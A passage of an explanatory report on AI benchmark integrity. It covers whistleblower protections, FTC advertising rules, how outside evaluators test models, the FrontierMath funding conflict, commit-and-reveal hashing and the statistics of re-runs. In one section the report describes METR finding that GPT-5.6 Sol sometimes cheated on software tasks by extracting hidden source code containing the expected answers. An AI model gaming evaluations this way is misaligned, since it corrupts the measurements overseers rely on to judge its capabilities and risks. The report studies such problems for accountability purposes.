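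Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law related to, or committed during, AI development, deployment or use. If advertising a score from an unreleased variant breaks federal advertising law, reporting it would seem to be protected. The bill could therefore do more for the engineer than SB 53 does, even though the bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with safety and security. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation.

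In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but want Congress to close several gaps. Researchers at independent testing organisations may discover that a developer has reported its results selectively, but the bill wouldn't protect them from the developer because they don't work for it. It also wouldn't cover reports about breaches of state law, so someone who reported only a violation of SB 53 would have no federal protection.

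The bill was still a proposal in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. On July 14, the defence bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate, getting 50 of the 60 votes it needed. *Democrats block NDAA with wind permitting language* (Picon, 2026) attributes the defeat to Democrats' concerns about the Iran war, not to the whistleblower provisions.

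### When a score misleads investors

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, it now also covers employees of subsidiaries and contractors. An engineer at Google or Meta could claim this protection for reporting a false benchmark score if they reasonably believed it had deceived shareholders.

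That would be easier to argue if an executive had quoted the score to investors as evidence that the company was ahead. A misleading row in a long table for programmers might not matter to investors. Staff at privately owned AI companies have a weaker claim to this protection, though that could change if their employers go public, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

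A contract can discourage staff from speaking even when the law protects them. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered him little protection.

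SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects. It also bars contracts that would prevent these employees from reporting violations under the general California law. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, bars employers from obstructing people who report to the SEC, including with a confidentiality agreement.

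Under the federal bill, employees could not sign away their rights and could go to court without first going through private arbitration. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also ban agreements that merely discourage reporting. This seems sensible, since an engineer who reads a threatening clause may never find out that the company couldn't enforce it.

These limits all concern reports to particular people and authorities, so they don't give the engineer a general right to publish run logs or discuss the launch with a reporter.

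### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that member states must write into national law. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that protection against retaliation did not automatically cover these reports until August 2, 2026.

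The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers more people than the California laws. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, unpaid trainees, people who work for contractors, former staff and job applicants. To be protected, they must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their information was true and concerned a breach within the directive's scope. A breach can be an illegal act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules.

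A false coding score on a launch page may not breach the AI Act. The duties the European Commission lists for companies that provide general-purpose models include keeping technical documentation, giving information to businesses that build on the model and, for the most advanced models, evaluating and reducing serious risks. The list doesn't cover tables on a launch page. But the engineer would have a much better case if the company put the same false score in its technical documentation or in the information it gave to those businesses. The directive also covers consumer protection, so a report about misleading advertising to consumers could qualify even if the score didn't breach the AI Act.

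The engineer can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, with documents, from people who have a professional connection to a provider of such models. According to eucrim, the office should say within fourteen working days whether it can handle the case, and normally give feedback within three months. A customer or rival without such a connection has to use a separate complaints tool, which isn't anonymous.

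Since August 2 the AI Office has been able to use enforcement powers to follow up such a report. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If the report concerns an unreleased variant, documents and access to the model could show which version earned the score.

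An engineer in California can apparently report to the AI Office too. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says that the SEC's whistleblower programme may protect US-based insiders who do so, but that the protection requires a separate procedure. The European directive may offer little help to someone whose employer dismisses them under American law.

### Whom the engineer can tell

| Law | Whom a protected person can tell |
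|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | A regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act |
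| EU Whistleblower Directive | The employer's reporting channel, a national authority, an EU body such as the AI Office or, under further conditions, the public |

The two California laws and the federal bill do not list journalists or online forums among the recipients of protected reports, so a public post like the one about Llama 4 would probably fall outside all three, even if everything in it were true. Gitau and colleagues recommend that Congress protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Disclosing an inflated coding score could meet the first condition, but such a score would hardly pose an imminent, serious danger.

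### The FTC's test for advertising

The engineer's case often depends on whether the launch claim is illegal. In the United States, the main law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. An advertisement is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

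The FTC also requires substantiation, which means a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a test result, the company must have evidence of that kind.

The FTC applied these principles to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the commission's analysis in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content; guessing would get 50% if half the texts in such a test were AI-written.

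In its complaint, the FTC also attributed the difference to how the model was trained. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as it claims, the FTC announced.

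### Would a launch table pass?

A score in a column under a product's name implies that the product on sale achieved it. If the score came from an unreleased variant, the company is using evidence about one model to support a claim about another. This resembles the Workado case, in which the FTC objected to broad claims about a tool with much narrower training. The claim also seems material, since buyers use evaluation results to decide which model to deploy. On these facts, the engineer would have reasonable grounds to report the table as deceptive, though the FTC might not act.

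The company's best defence would be that it disclosed how it got the score, as Meta partly did for Llama 4. Under the FTC's policy, accurate small print doesn't necessarily make up for a misleading headline. Customers also can't tell from the word "experimental" that a variant is unavailable to them. But the FTC also considers the audience. Professional software buyers are more likely than ordinary consumers to read a footnote about a harness, so a flattering setup would be hard to challenge if the company described it clearly.

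A company could also argue that there is no agreed way to measure AI performance. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for reliable evidence behind such claims are still developing. This argument is strong in disputes about effort levels or harnesses, as with OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores, because experts disagree about which setup is fairer. It's much weaker in the engineer's case, because no measuring standard is needed to establish whether the company sold the model it tested.

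Testing many variants and publishing only the best score is harder to classify. If the company releases the variant it tested, the published score is a real result for the product, although luck probably inflated it. The FTC would have to argue that leaving out the other attempts misled buyers. This would be easier to argue if the selection had changed which of two models ranked higher than if it had added half a point to a large lead. Vague boasts, such as OpenAI's "world's most intelligent and aligned model", are even harder to challenge because they contain no measurement a regulator could check.

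### Legal action over accuracy figures

Before the Workado case, in September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what any metric or benchmark in its marketing means and how it calculated the result. A similar rule for benchmark tables at model launches would address many of the complaints about undisclosed settings.

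Both cases concerned one product's error rate in one kind of work. Companies usually make a less direct promise in launch tables, because customers don't buy a model to solve the tasks in SWE-bench. They have to infer from the score how well the model will do their own work, so the company has more room to argue that it promised nothing specific.

Investors who sue over a false score have more to prove than the FTC does. In a typical American securities-fraud case, they must show that the statement was false and important, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. For widely traded shares, courts can presume reliance because the market price reflects public information. The cause of the loss is harder to prove. If the shares fall after a disappointing launch, the company can blame the model's real weaknesses, a rival's release or a fall in technology stocks.

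Investors also have to show that the company knew the statement was false or acted recklessly. The launch table alone can't show this, but a dated memo that an engineer sent to a manager before publication might.

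## How outsiders test models they can reach only through the developer

A regulator or investor who doubts a launch claim needs someone outside the company to repeat the test. If the model is closed, the tester has to send every question to the developer's service or to a host the developer licenses. The developer therefore controls which version the tester reaches, when testing can start and sometimes what the tester may publish.

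### Running the test

Testers usually reach a model through an ordinary account for the developer's programming interface (API), but some models are released without an API. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes testing three such models by typing difficult mathematics problems into the companies' web apps and grading the answers by hand. One of them, GPT-5 Pro, solved six of 48 problems this way, and six again when Epoch later reran it through a new API. It solved only four of the problems in both runs.

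The tester then fixes the model version and the settings. Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature and leaves the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) empty. On FrontierMath, its benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, a model may use up to a million tokens and has to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the limit was previously 100,000 tokens. Epoch raised it in November 2025 because models kept running out, and then reran some of the best recent models.

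Repeated runs show how much of a score is noise. Epoch ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on the science test GPQA Diamond and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch attributes such gaps to differences in settings, but often can't tell which setting is responsible because the other tester hasn't published its prompt and temperature.

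Requests also fail, so the tester needs a rule for counting the failures. When ARC Prize ran OpenAI's o3 at high effort on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but its score would be about 30% if the missing answers counted as wrong. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the partial result, but ARC Prize kept it off the leaderboard because the tasks the model answered were probably the easier ones.

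Epoch's default settings accept a run if no more than 2% of its problems fail to complete. When Gemini 3 Pro's API produced an unusual number of errors, Epoch retried each failed problem at least ten times before marking it wrong. The errors hardly affected the result, since the model lost only 10 of 290 problems to them and scored 38%. Grok 4's result on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, is much less certain. It scored 2%, but 8 of the 48 problems hit network errors or timeouts, and Epoch sent them straight to scoring without an answer. If Grok had solved all eight, it would have scored about 19%.

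Cheating can matter even more than errors. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
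|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It was right to publish all three, because a reader who saw only one would not have known how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

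Finally, the tester publishes the method, the margin of error and, if possible, the logs. Epoch puts a CAPTCHA in front of its logs so that web crawlers don't collect the questions for training data. For FrontierMath, it publishes only the logs from runs on public sample problems, so outsiders can't check how it graded the private ones.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

The main evaluators differ in what they test and in how much they depend on the developers.

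| Evaluator | What it checks | When it gets access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mathematics, science and coding | Mostly after release, sometimes before | Mainly donors, plus paid work for AI companies |
| Artificial Analysis | A composite of many tests | Early enough to publish on launch day in some cases | It is a commercial firm |
| ARC Prize | Puzzles and games that come without instructions | Often before launch | A non-profit with sponsors that include AI labs |
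| METR | Long software tasks and the risk of losing control of AI | Before release with the developer, or afterwards without it | Donors, while AI companies supply free tokens |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Typically days before launch | The British government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National security risks | Before launch, under agreements with developers | The US government |

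Epoch's largest recent grant was $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The page also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and discloses that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. xAI paid for the Grok 4 test above, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the 2% result. That is some evidence of independence, although one unflattering result can't show that money never influences Epoch.

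METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for tests. Free tokens are a weaker tie than a fee, but METR would need a lot of money to replace them.

Government institutes need the developers' cooperation but not their money. Tokenfeed's *The government gets early access to AI* lists five companies that have agreements with CAISI (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) and reports that some of them supply models with reduced safeguards. Testing these versions helps show what a model could do if misused.

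Testers often have little time before a launch. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to help collect the published figures and spot-checked some of them. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The British institute had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6, and CAISI had about a week for each. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

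A week may be enough to run a finished benchmark, but not to design a new experiment when a model behaves strangely. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 for this reason. Many developers don't publish the length of access, so the published cases may not be typical.

### The model behind the name

Outside testers can see a model's answers but not its weights, and they have to trust that the service is running the model it names. Before launch, the developer may give them a checkpoint (a saved state of a model still in training), and the released model may differ from it. Apollo received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 two days apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, much better access than customers have.

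After launch, one name can refer to several models. For example, Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed test questions to a weaker model. The developer can also change the routing, the safeguards or the hosting software without changing the name. A dated model name makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Testers can look for such changes by running the same public questions at intervals and comparing the answers task by task. A clear drop in performance would show that something had changed, but not whether the cause was the model, the safeguards or a hosting fault. Testers could not distinguish small changes from random variation. They also cannot use this method to check last month's score if the developer has already retired the version that produced it.

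### Private questions on the developer's servers

Outsiders who test a closed model on secret questions have to send those questions to the developer, which could gain from knowing them. Some services promise not to keep customers' data, but outsiders can't verify that. Testers can at least withhold the answers. A developer that wanted to cheat would then have to pay experts to solve the questions, which is expensive but possible.

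Epoch avoided the problem for DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model on Fireworks, a separate hosting company, which was possible only because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Epoch first checked on public benchmarks that the model did equally well there and on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks had so many API errors that Epoch tested only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

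A private test set is therefore most trustworthy the first time outsiders use it on a company's models. Each later test relies more on the company's promise that it has not kept the questions.

### Access with conditions

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

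METR's openness about these terms makes its report more believable, but readers still can't see any reports a developer has blocked. Secrecy also limits how many colleagues within METR can review the work. At the strictest level described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model.

Testers also have a reason not to embarrass a developer, since it may then deny them early access to its next model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each past evaluation as a partnership or as having no company involvement. All three evaluations with no company involvement covered Chinese models whose weights are public. For closed models, METR has mostly worked with the developer.

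Governments can cut off access too. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide on June 12, 2026, after a US government directive. Epoch published its evaluation of the two models the same day, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Evaluates Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Buntz's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was still unavailable two weeks later. During that time, outside testers without special access couldn't repeat Epoch's measurements or Anthropic's. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, also at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

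### FrontierMath and the o3 score

The best-known conflict of interest in AI benchmarking involves FrontierMath. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems that would take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Because the problems were unpublished, most people assumed no AI company could see them.

OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on December 20. Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support in an updated version of the FrontierMath paper, without mentioning the ownership or the access.

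Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss problems by email. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch had told some of them that an AI lab was paying, but hadn't said which one.

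At the December presentation, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every other model scored below 2%. In OpenAI's own test, o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computation per question.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, made the arrangement public. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that "we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it.

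Other readers pointed out that a company can benefit from test questions without training on them. It can run every experimental model on the benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score. Others in the discussion quoted OpenAI as denying that FrontierMath had guided o3's development at all. The critic Gary Marcus nevertheless called the presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). The criticism of the secrecy was justified, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

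Epoch's main safeguard, a held-out problem set, was also unfinished. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed the 25% score but couldn't vouch for it. The planned set had 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that the test would no longer use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He was right, although withholding the solutions still makes cheating harder.

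### Why Epoch got a lower score

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On April 18 Epoch published its own result of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Three plausible causes could all have contributed to the gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI described the public version as "tuned for speed". On ARC-AGI-1, the preview had scored 76% in its cheaper setting, while the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Those settings aren't equivalent, but OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's level of computation wasn't available in the product.

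The amount of computation probably affected the FrontierMath scores as well. Chen had mentioned it on stage, and the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch said OpenAI might also have used a more powerful harness.

The problem sets also differed, since OpenAI had used a November version with 180 problems and Epoch a February version with 290. This can't explain the whole gap if the February set included the original problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, which would be 15.5% of the larger set even if the same model had failed every added problem. Chance error on 290 problems is only about 3.5 points either way, so the model, the computation or the harness must also have made a difference.

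The 25% was therefore probably a real result for a system that customers couldn't buy, much like Meta's LMArena rating for Llama 4. OpenAI was more open than Meta, since Chen mentioned the special setting when announcing the score. The drop to 10% isn't evidence of contamination, because too many other things had changed.

### What Epoch changed afterwards

In June 2025, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in its models' scores on the benchmark. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, inform every contributor and name the funders at release.

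Epoch AI has largely done this with *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a later benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch offers the programs that check solutions to any company for a fee, and promises uniform terms with no exclusive deals. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot.

The original FrontierMath still has its old conflict, but Epoch now discloses it and holds back more. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI has and gives separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro:

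| Part of the benchmark | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 (OpenAI has the questions) |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 (OpenAI has neither questions nor solutions) |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have done better on the problems it could have seen than on the held-out ones. It did better on Tiers 1–3 but worse on Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could miss a considerable advantage, because with only 53 held-out problems, the 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points.

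In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery of these errors, because outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't read.

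### Ties to the author of a test

A developer can also have a conflict of interest through its ties to the people who wrote a test. Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety created Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. Alexandr Wang was Scale's chief executive at the time. He joined Meta through its 2025 deal with Scale and runs the laboratory behind the Muse Spark models.

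When Meta publishes a Muse Spark score on this exam, it should disclose the connection next to the score. People who helped build a test may know its private questions or weak points, and readers can't judge that risk unless they know about the connection. Meta didn't write the exam, though, and Wang's former job isn't evidence that anyone at Meta trained on its questions. The best way to address the suspicion is to have an outside tester score the model on new questions that neither company has seen.

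The conflict is more direct when a developer writes the benchmark itself, as Anthropic did with BioMysteryBench. The developer can choose tasks that suit its model without noticing. Other companies should then get the same chance to prepare their models on sample tasks, and someone other than the developer should run the final test.

### Held-out tests run by someone else

The simplest way to reduce the need for trust is for an organisation outside the labs to write the questions, keep them secret and run the test. Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropic funders to pay for this, which would also remove the conflict of interest that damaged FrontierMath. The approaches they consider promising include benchmarks that add new questions every month and tests that generate their tasks during the run.

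New questions limit the harm if a developer has saved the old ones from its logs, but they make scores from different months harder to compare unless the tester reruns older models on each new set. Readers also have to trust the tester, who could make mistakes, favour a client or quietly change the answer key after seeing the results.

### Publishing a hash first

Commit-and-reveal deals with the last of these worries. Before the test, the tester publishes a hash of the questions or answers, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. After the test, the tester publishes the questions or answers themselves. Even a slight change to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash when a good modern method is used to compute it.

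Suppose a test has one question and the tester's answer is 7. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the character "7" into a string that begins 7902699b and "8" into one that begins 2c624232. If the tester publishes the first string on Monday, they can't claim on Friday that the answer was always 8.

In this example, a developer could find the answer by hashing every number from 0 to 9 and seeing which hash matches. To prevent this, the tester hashes the answer together with a salt, a long random string. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. On Friday the tester publishes the answer and the salt, so anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with Monday's.

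For a real benchmark, the tester would hash one file containing the questions, the answer key, the scoring code and the list of models to test. Readers could then verify that none of it had changed after the results came in. Publishing the questions makes them useless for a secret test of the next model, so the tester might hash each question separately and reveal only some of them.

A matching hash doesn't show that a test is good, since the tester may have committed to a wrong answer. It also doesn't show who had read the questions before the hash was made. If Epoch had published a hash of FrontierMath in November 2024, OpenAI would still have had most of the solutions, and the benchmark would still have contained the errors that Epoch found in 2026. A dishonest tester could also commit to ten different answer keys and reveal only the one that favours a client. Readers can rule that out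 only if all the commitments are public and the tester has to reveal the answer key behind each one.

### Hiding the model's name from the judge

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies commit-and-reveal to AI judges, which score other models' answers. A judge might give an answer a higher score if it is told that a famous model wrote it. In the paper's protocol, the judge scores an anonymous answer and records a salted hash of the score on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The protocol reveals the name of the model that wrote the answer only after the hash is recorded. The judge then submits the score and the salt, and a program checks them against the hash.

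To show that knowing who wrote an answer can bias a judge, Pardasani and Singh had seven models judge three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the name of the model that wrote each answer. They report that the names had almost no effect on factual questions but larger effects on politically sensitive ones. For example, GLM 5.1 changed its scores for the Indian model Sarvam M by an average of 7 points on questions about the chip war.

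This evidence is weak. The main results cover 18 pairs of judge and author for factual questions and another 18 for subjective ones. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about one "significant" result in each group. The study found one for factual questions and two for subjective ones, and none would pass a standard correction for making 18 comparisons. The direction of the effects is also unclear, because Pardasani and Singh define the gap as the anonymous score minus the named one but describe positive gaps as increases after naming. They call the study a pilot and want larger samples.

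The protocol could still be useful, since blind judging is sensible even if the bias turns out to be small. But it proves only that the judge fixed its score before the official reveal. The judge might recognise the author's style, as Pardasani and Singh acknowledge, or whoever runs the judge could privately give it the author's name. The hash also doesn't need a blockchain, because any public record with a reliable date would do.

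Their claim that the method would greatly reduce the work of outside testers seems too optimistic. A developer could have an unreleased variant write the answers, and the ledger would then record an accurate score for the wrong model. Pardasani and Singh mention another technique, zkLLM, that addresses this gap by letting a provider prove that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's weights. One proof takes around 15 minutes, so proving 500 single answers one after another would take about 125 hours. The developer would also have to show that the model in the proof is the one it sells.

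## How outsiders re-run models whose weights are public

An outsider who downloads an open-weight model can keep the files, so the developer can't swap or retire the model between two tests. The files also allow other checks, such as the parameter comparison that linked Huawei's Pangu to Qwen. But the tester has to supply everything else, including the prompt format, the hardware and the software that runs the model. A mistake in any of these can lower the score, so a low score in a re-run is at first only a reason to investigate.

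### The procedure

1. Download the exact files the developer released and record a hash of each one. Include the chat template, a small file that controls how the software formats a conversation for the model.
2. Use the prompt format, temperature and output limit behind the claimed score, or the developer's general recommendations if it didn't disclose them.
3. Reproduce one of the developer's other scores as a control. If the control is low too, the setup is probably at fault.
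4. Run the disputed benchmark several times, in the developer's harness if it is available.
5. Compare the results with the developer's, task by task.
6. Send the developer the settings and the tasks that differ, and ask what could explain the gap.
7. Publish the logs and settings, whether or not the scores match.

CAISI, the US government's testing institute, tested GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the institute downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. As controls, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on the science test GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026.

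A control catches only faults that affect its result. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, uses AIME 2025 with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, because long answers expose memory faults and rounding errors that short tests miss (Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*). A successful control is also no evidence against contamination, because a model that has memorised the questions will answer them correctly on anyone's machine.

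### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose a developer claims 81% on a benchmark of 500 tasks and an outsider measures 76%. The two scores have standard errors of 1.75 and 1.91 points, so the standard error of the difference is

√(1.75² + 1.91²) ≈ 2.6 points

The gap is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the two systems were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time, so the outsider can't clearly rule out chance.

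Because both runs used the same 500 tasks, a task-by-task comparison is more precise. Let b be the number of tasks solved only in the developer's run and c the number solved only in the re-run. A five-point gap means that b − c = 25. If the systems were equally good, b and c would differ only by luck, typically by about √(b + c), so the gap in standard errors is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

| Solved only in the developer's run | Solved only in the re-run | z | Probability of such a gap by chance |
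|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 72 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 50 | 25 | 2.9 | 0.4% |
| 35 | 10 | 3.7 | 0.02% |

The first row applies if success in one run is unrelated to success in the other. The other rows are more realistic, because two runs of the same model normally agree on most tasks. In those rows, the same five-point gap is strong evidence of a real difference.

If the developer hasn't published its result for each task, the outsider can still repeat the test. If five runs score 75.2%, 76.4%, 75.8%, 77.0% and 75.6%, they average 76% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a single run of the same system would hardly ever reach the developer's 81%. If the five runs instead ranged from 73.6% to 78.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, a further run would land five or more points from the average about 6% of the time. That figure allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate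 of the true spread. The developer's 81% could also be the best of several runs, in which case luck would explain more of the gap.

The spread of scores across runs also helps check the setup. Random variation in the answers can't produce a standard deviation above about 1.9 points for a 76% score on 500 separate tasks. A much larger spread suggests that something else changes between runs, such as the number of requests that time out.

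### Innocent causes of a lower score

A gap too large for chance shows that the two systems performed differently, but the weights may still be identical.

The prompt is a common cause of these gaps. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a format from Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower, which would be enough to explain the whole gap in the example above. The chat template can matter just as much. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, vLLM's account of debugging Kimi K2 on its serving software, advises testers to use copies of the model with templates newer than a particular update. Someone who downloaded the model earlier could have the wrong template even if the weights are correct.

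Moonshot AI said wrong sampling settings caused a "significant portion" of the odd benchmark scores users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking. It then made its own service enforce the correct temperature.

Hosts often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision, such as eight bits per number instead of sixteen. This saves memory, but the rounding can make the model slightly worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users, and relied on its controls to show that the rounding did no significant harm.

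An output limit that is too low can stop a reasoning model before it gives an answer, and the harness then marks the task as failed. Testers can easily check for this by counting the responses that hit the limit, because serving software normally records why each response ended.

Differences between harnesses are harder to remove. CAISI warns that its scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. In its late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 scored 63.0%, compared with the 74.9% that OpenAI had reported. Kimi's 56.2% in the same test is therefore poor evidence against any score that Moonshot measured in another harness. The seven-point gap between Kimi and GPT-5 is more informative because CAISI tested both under the same conditions.

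Faults can also raise a score, as the leaked fixes did for IQuest-Coder, so a tester who reproduces a claimed score exactly may have repeated the developer's mistake.

### How much hosting companies differ

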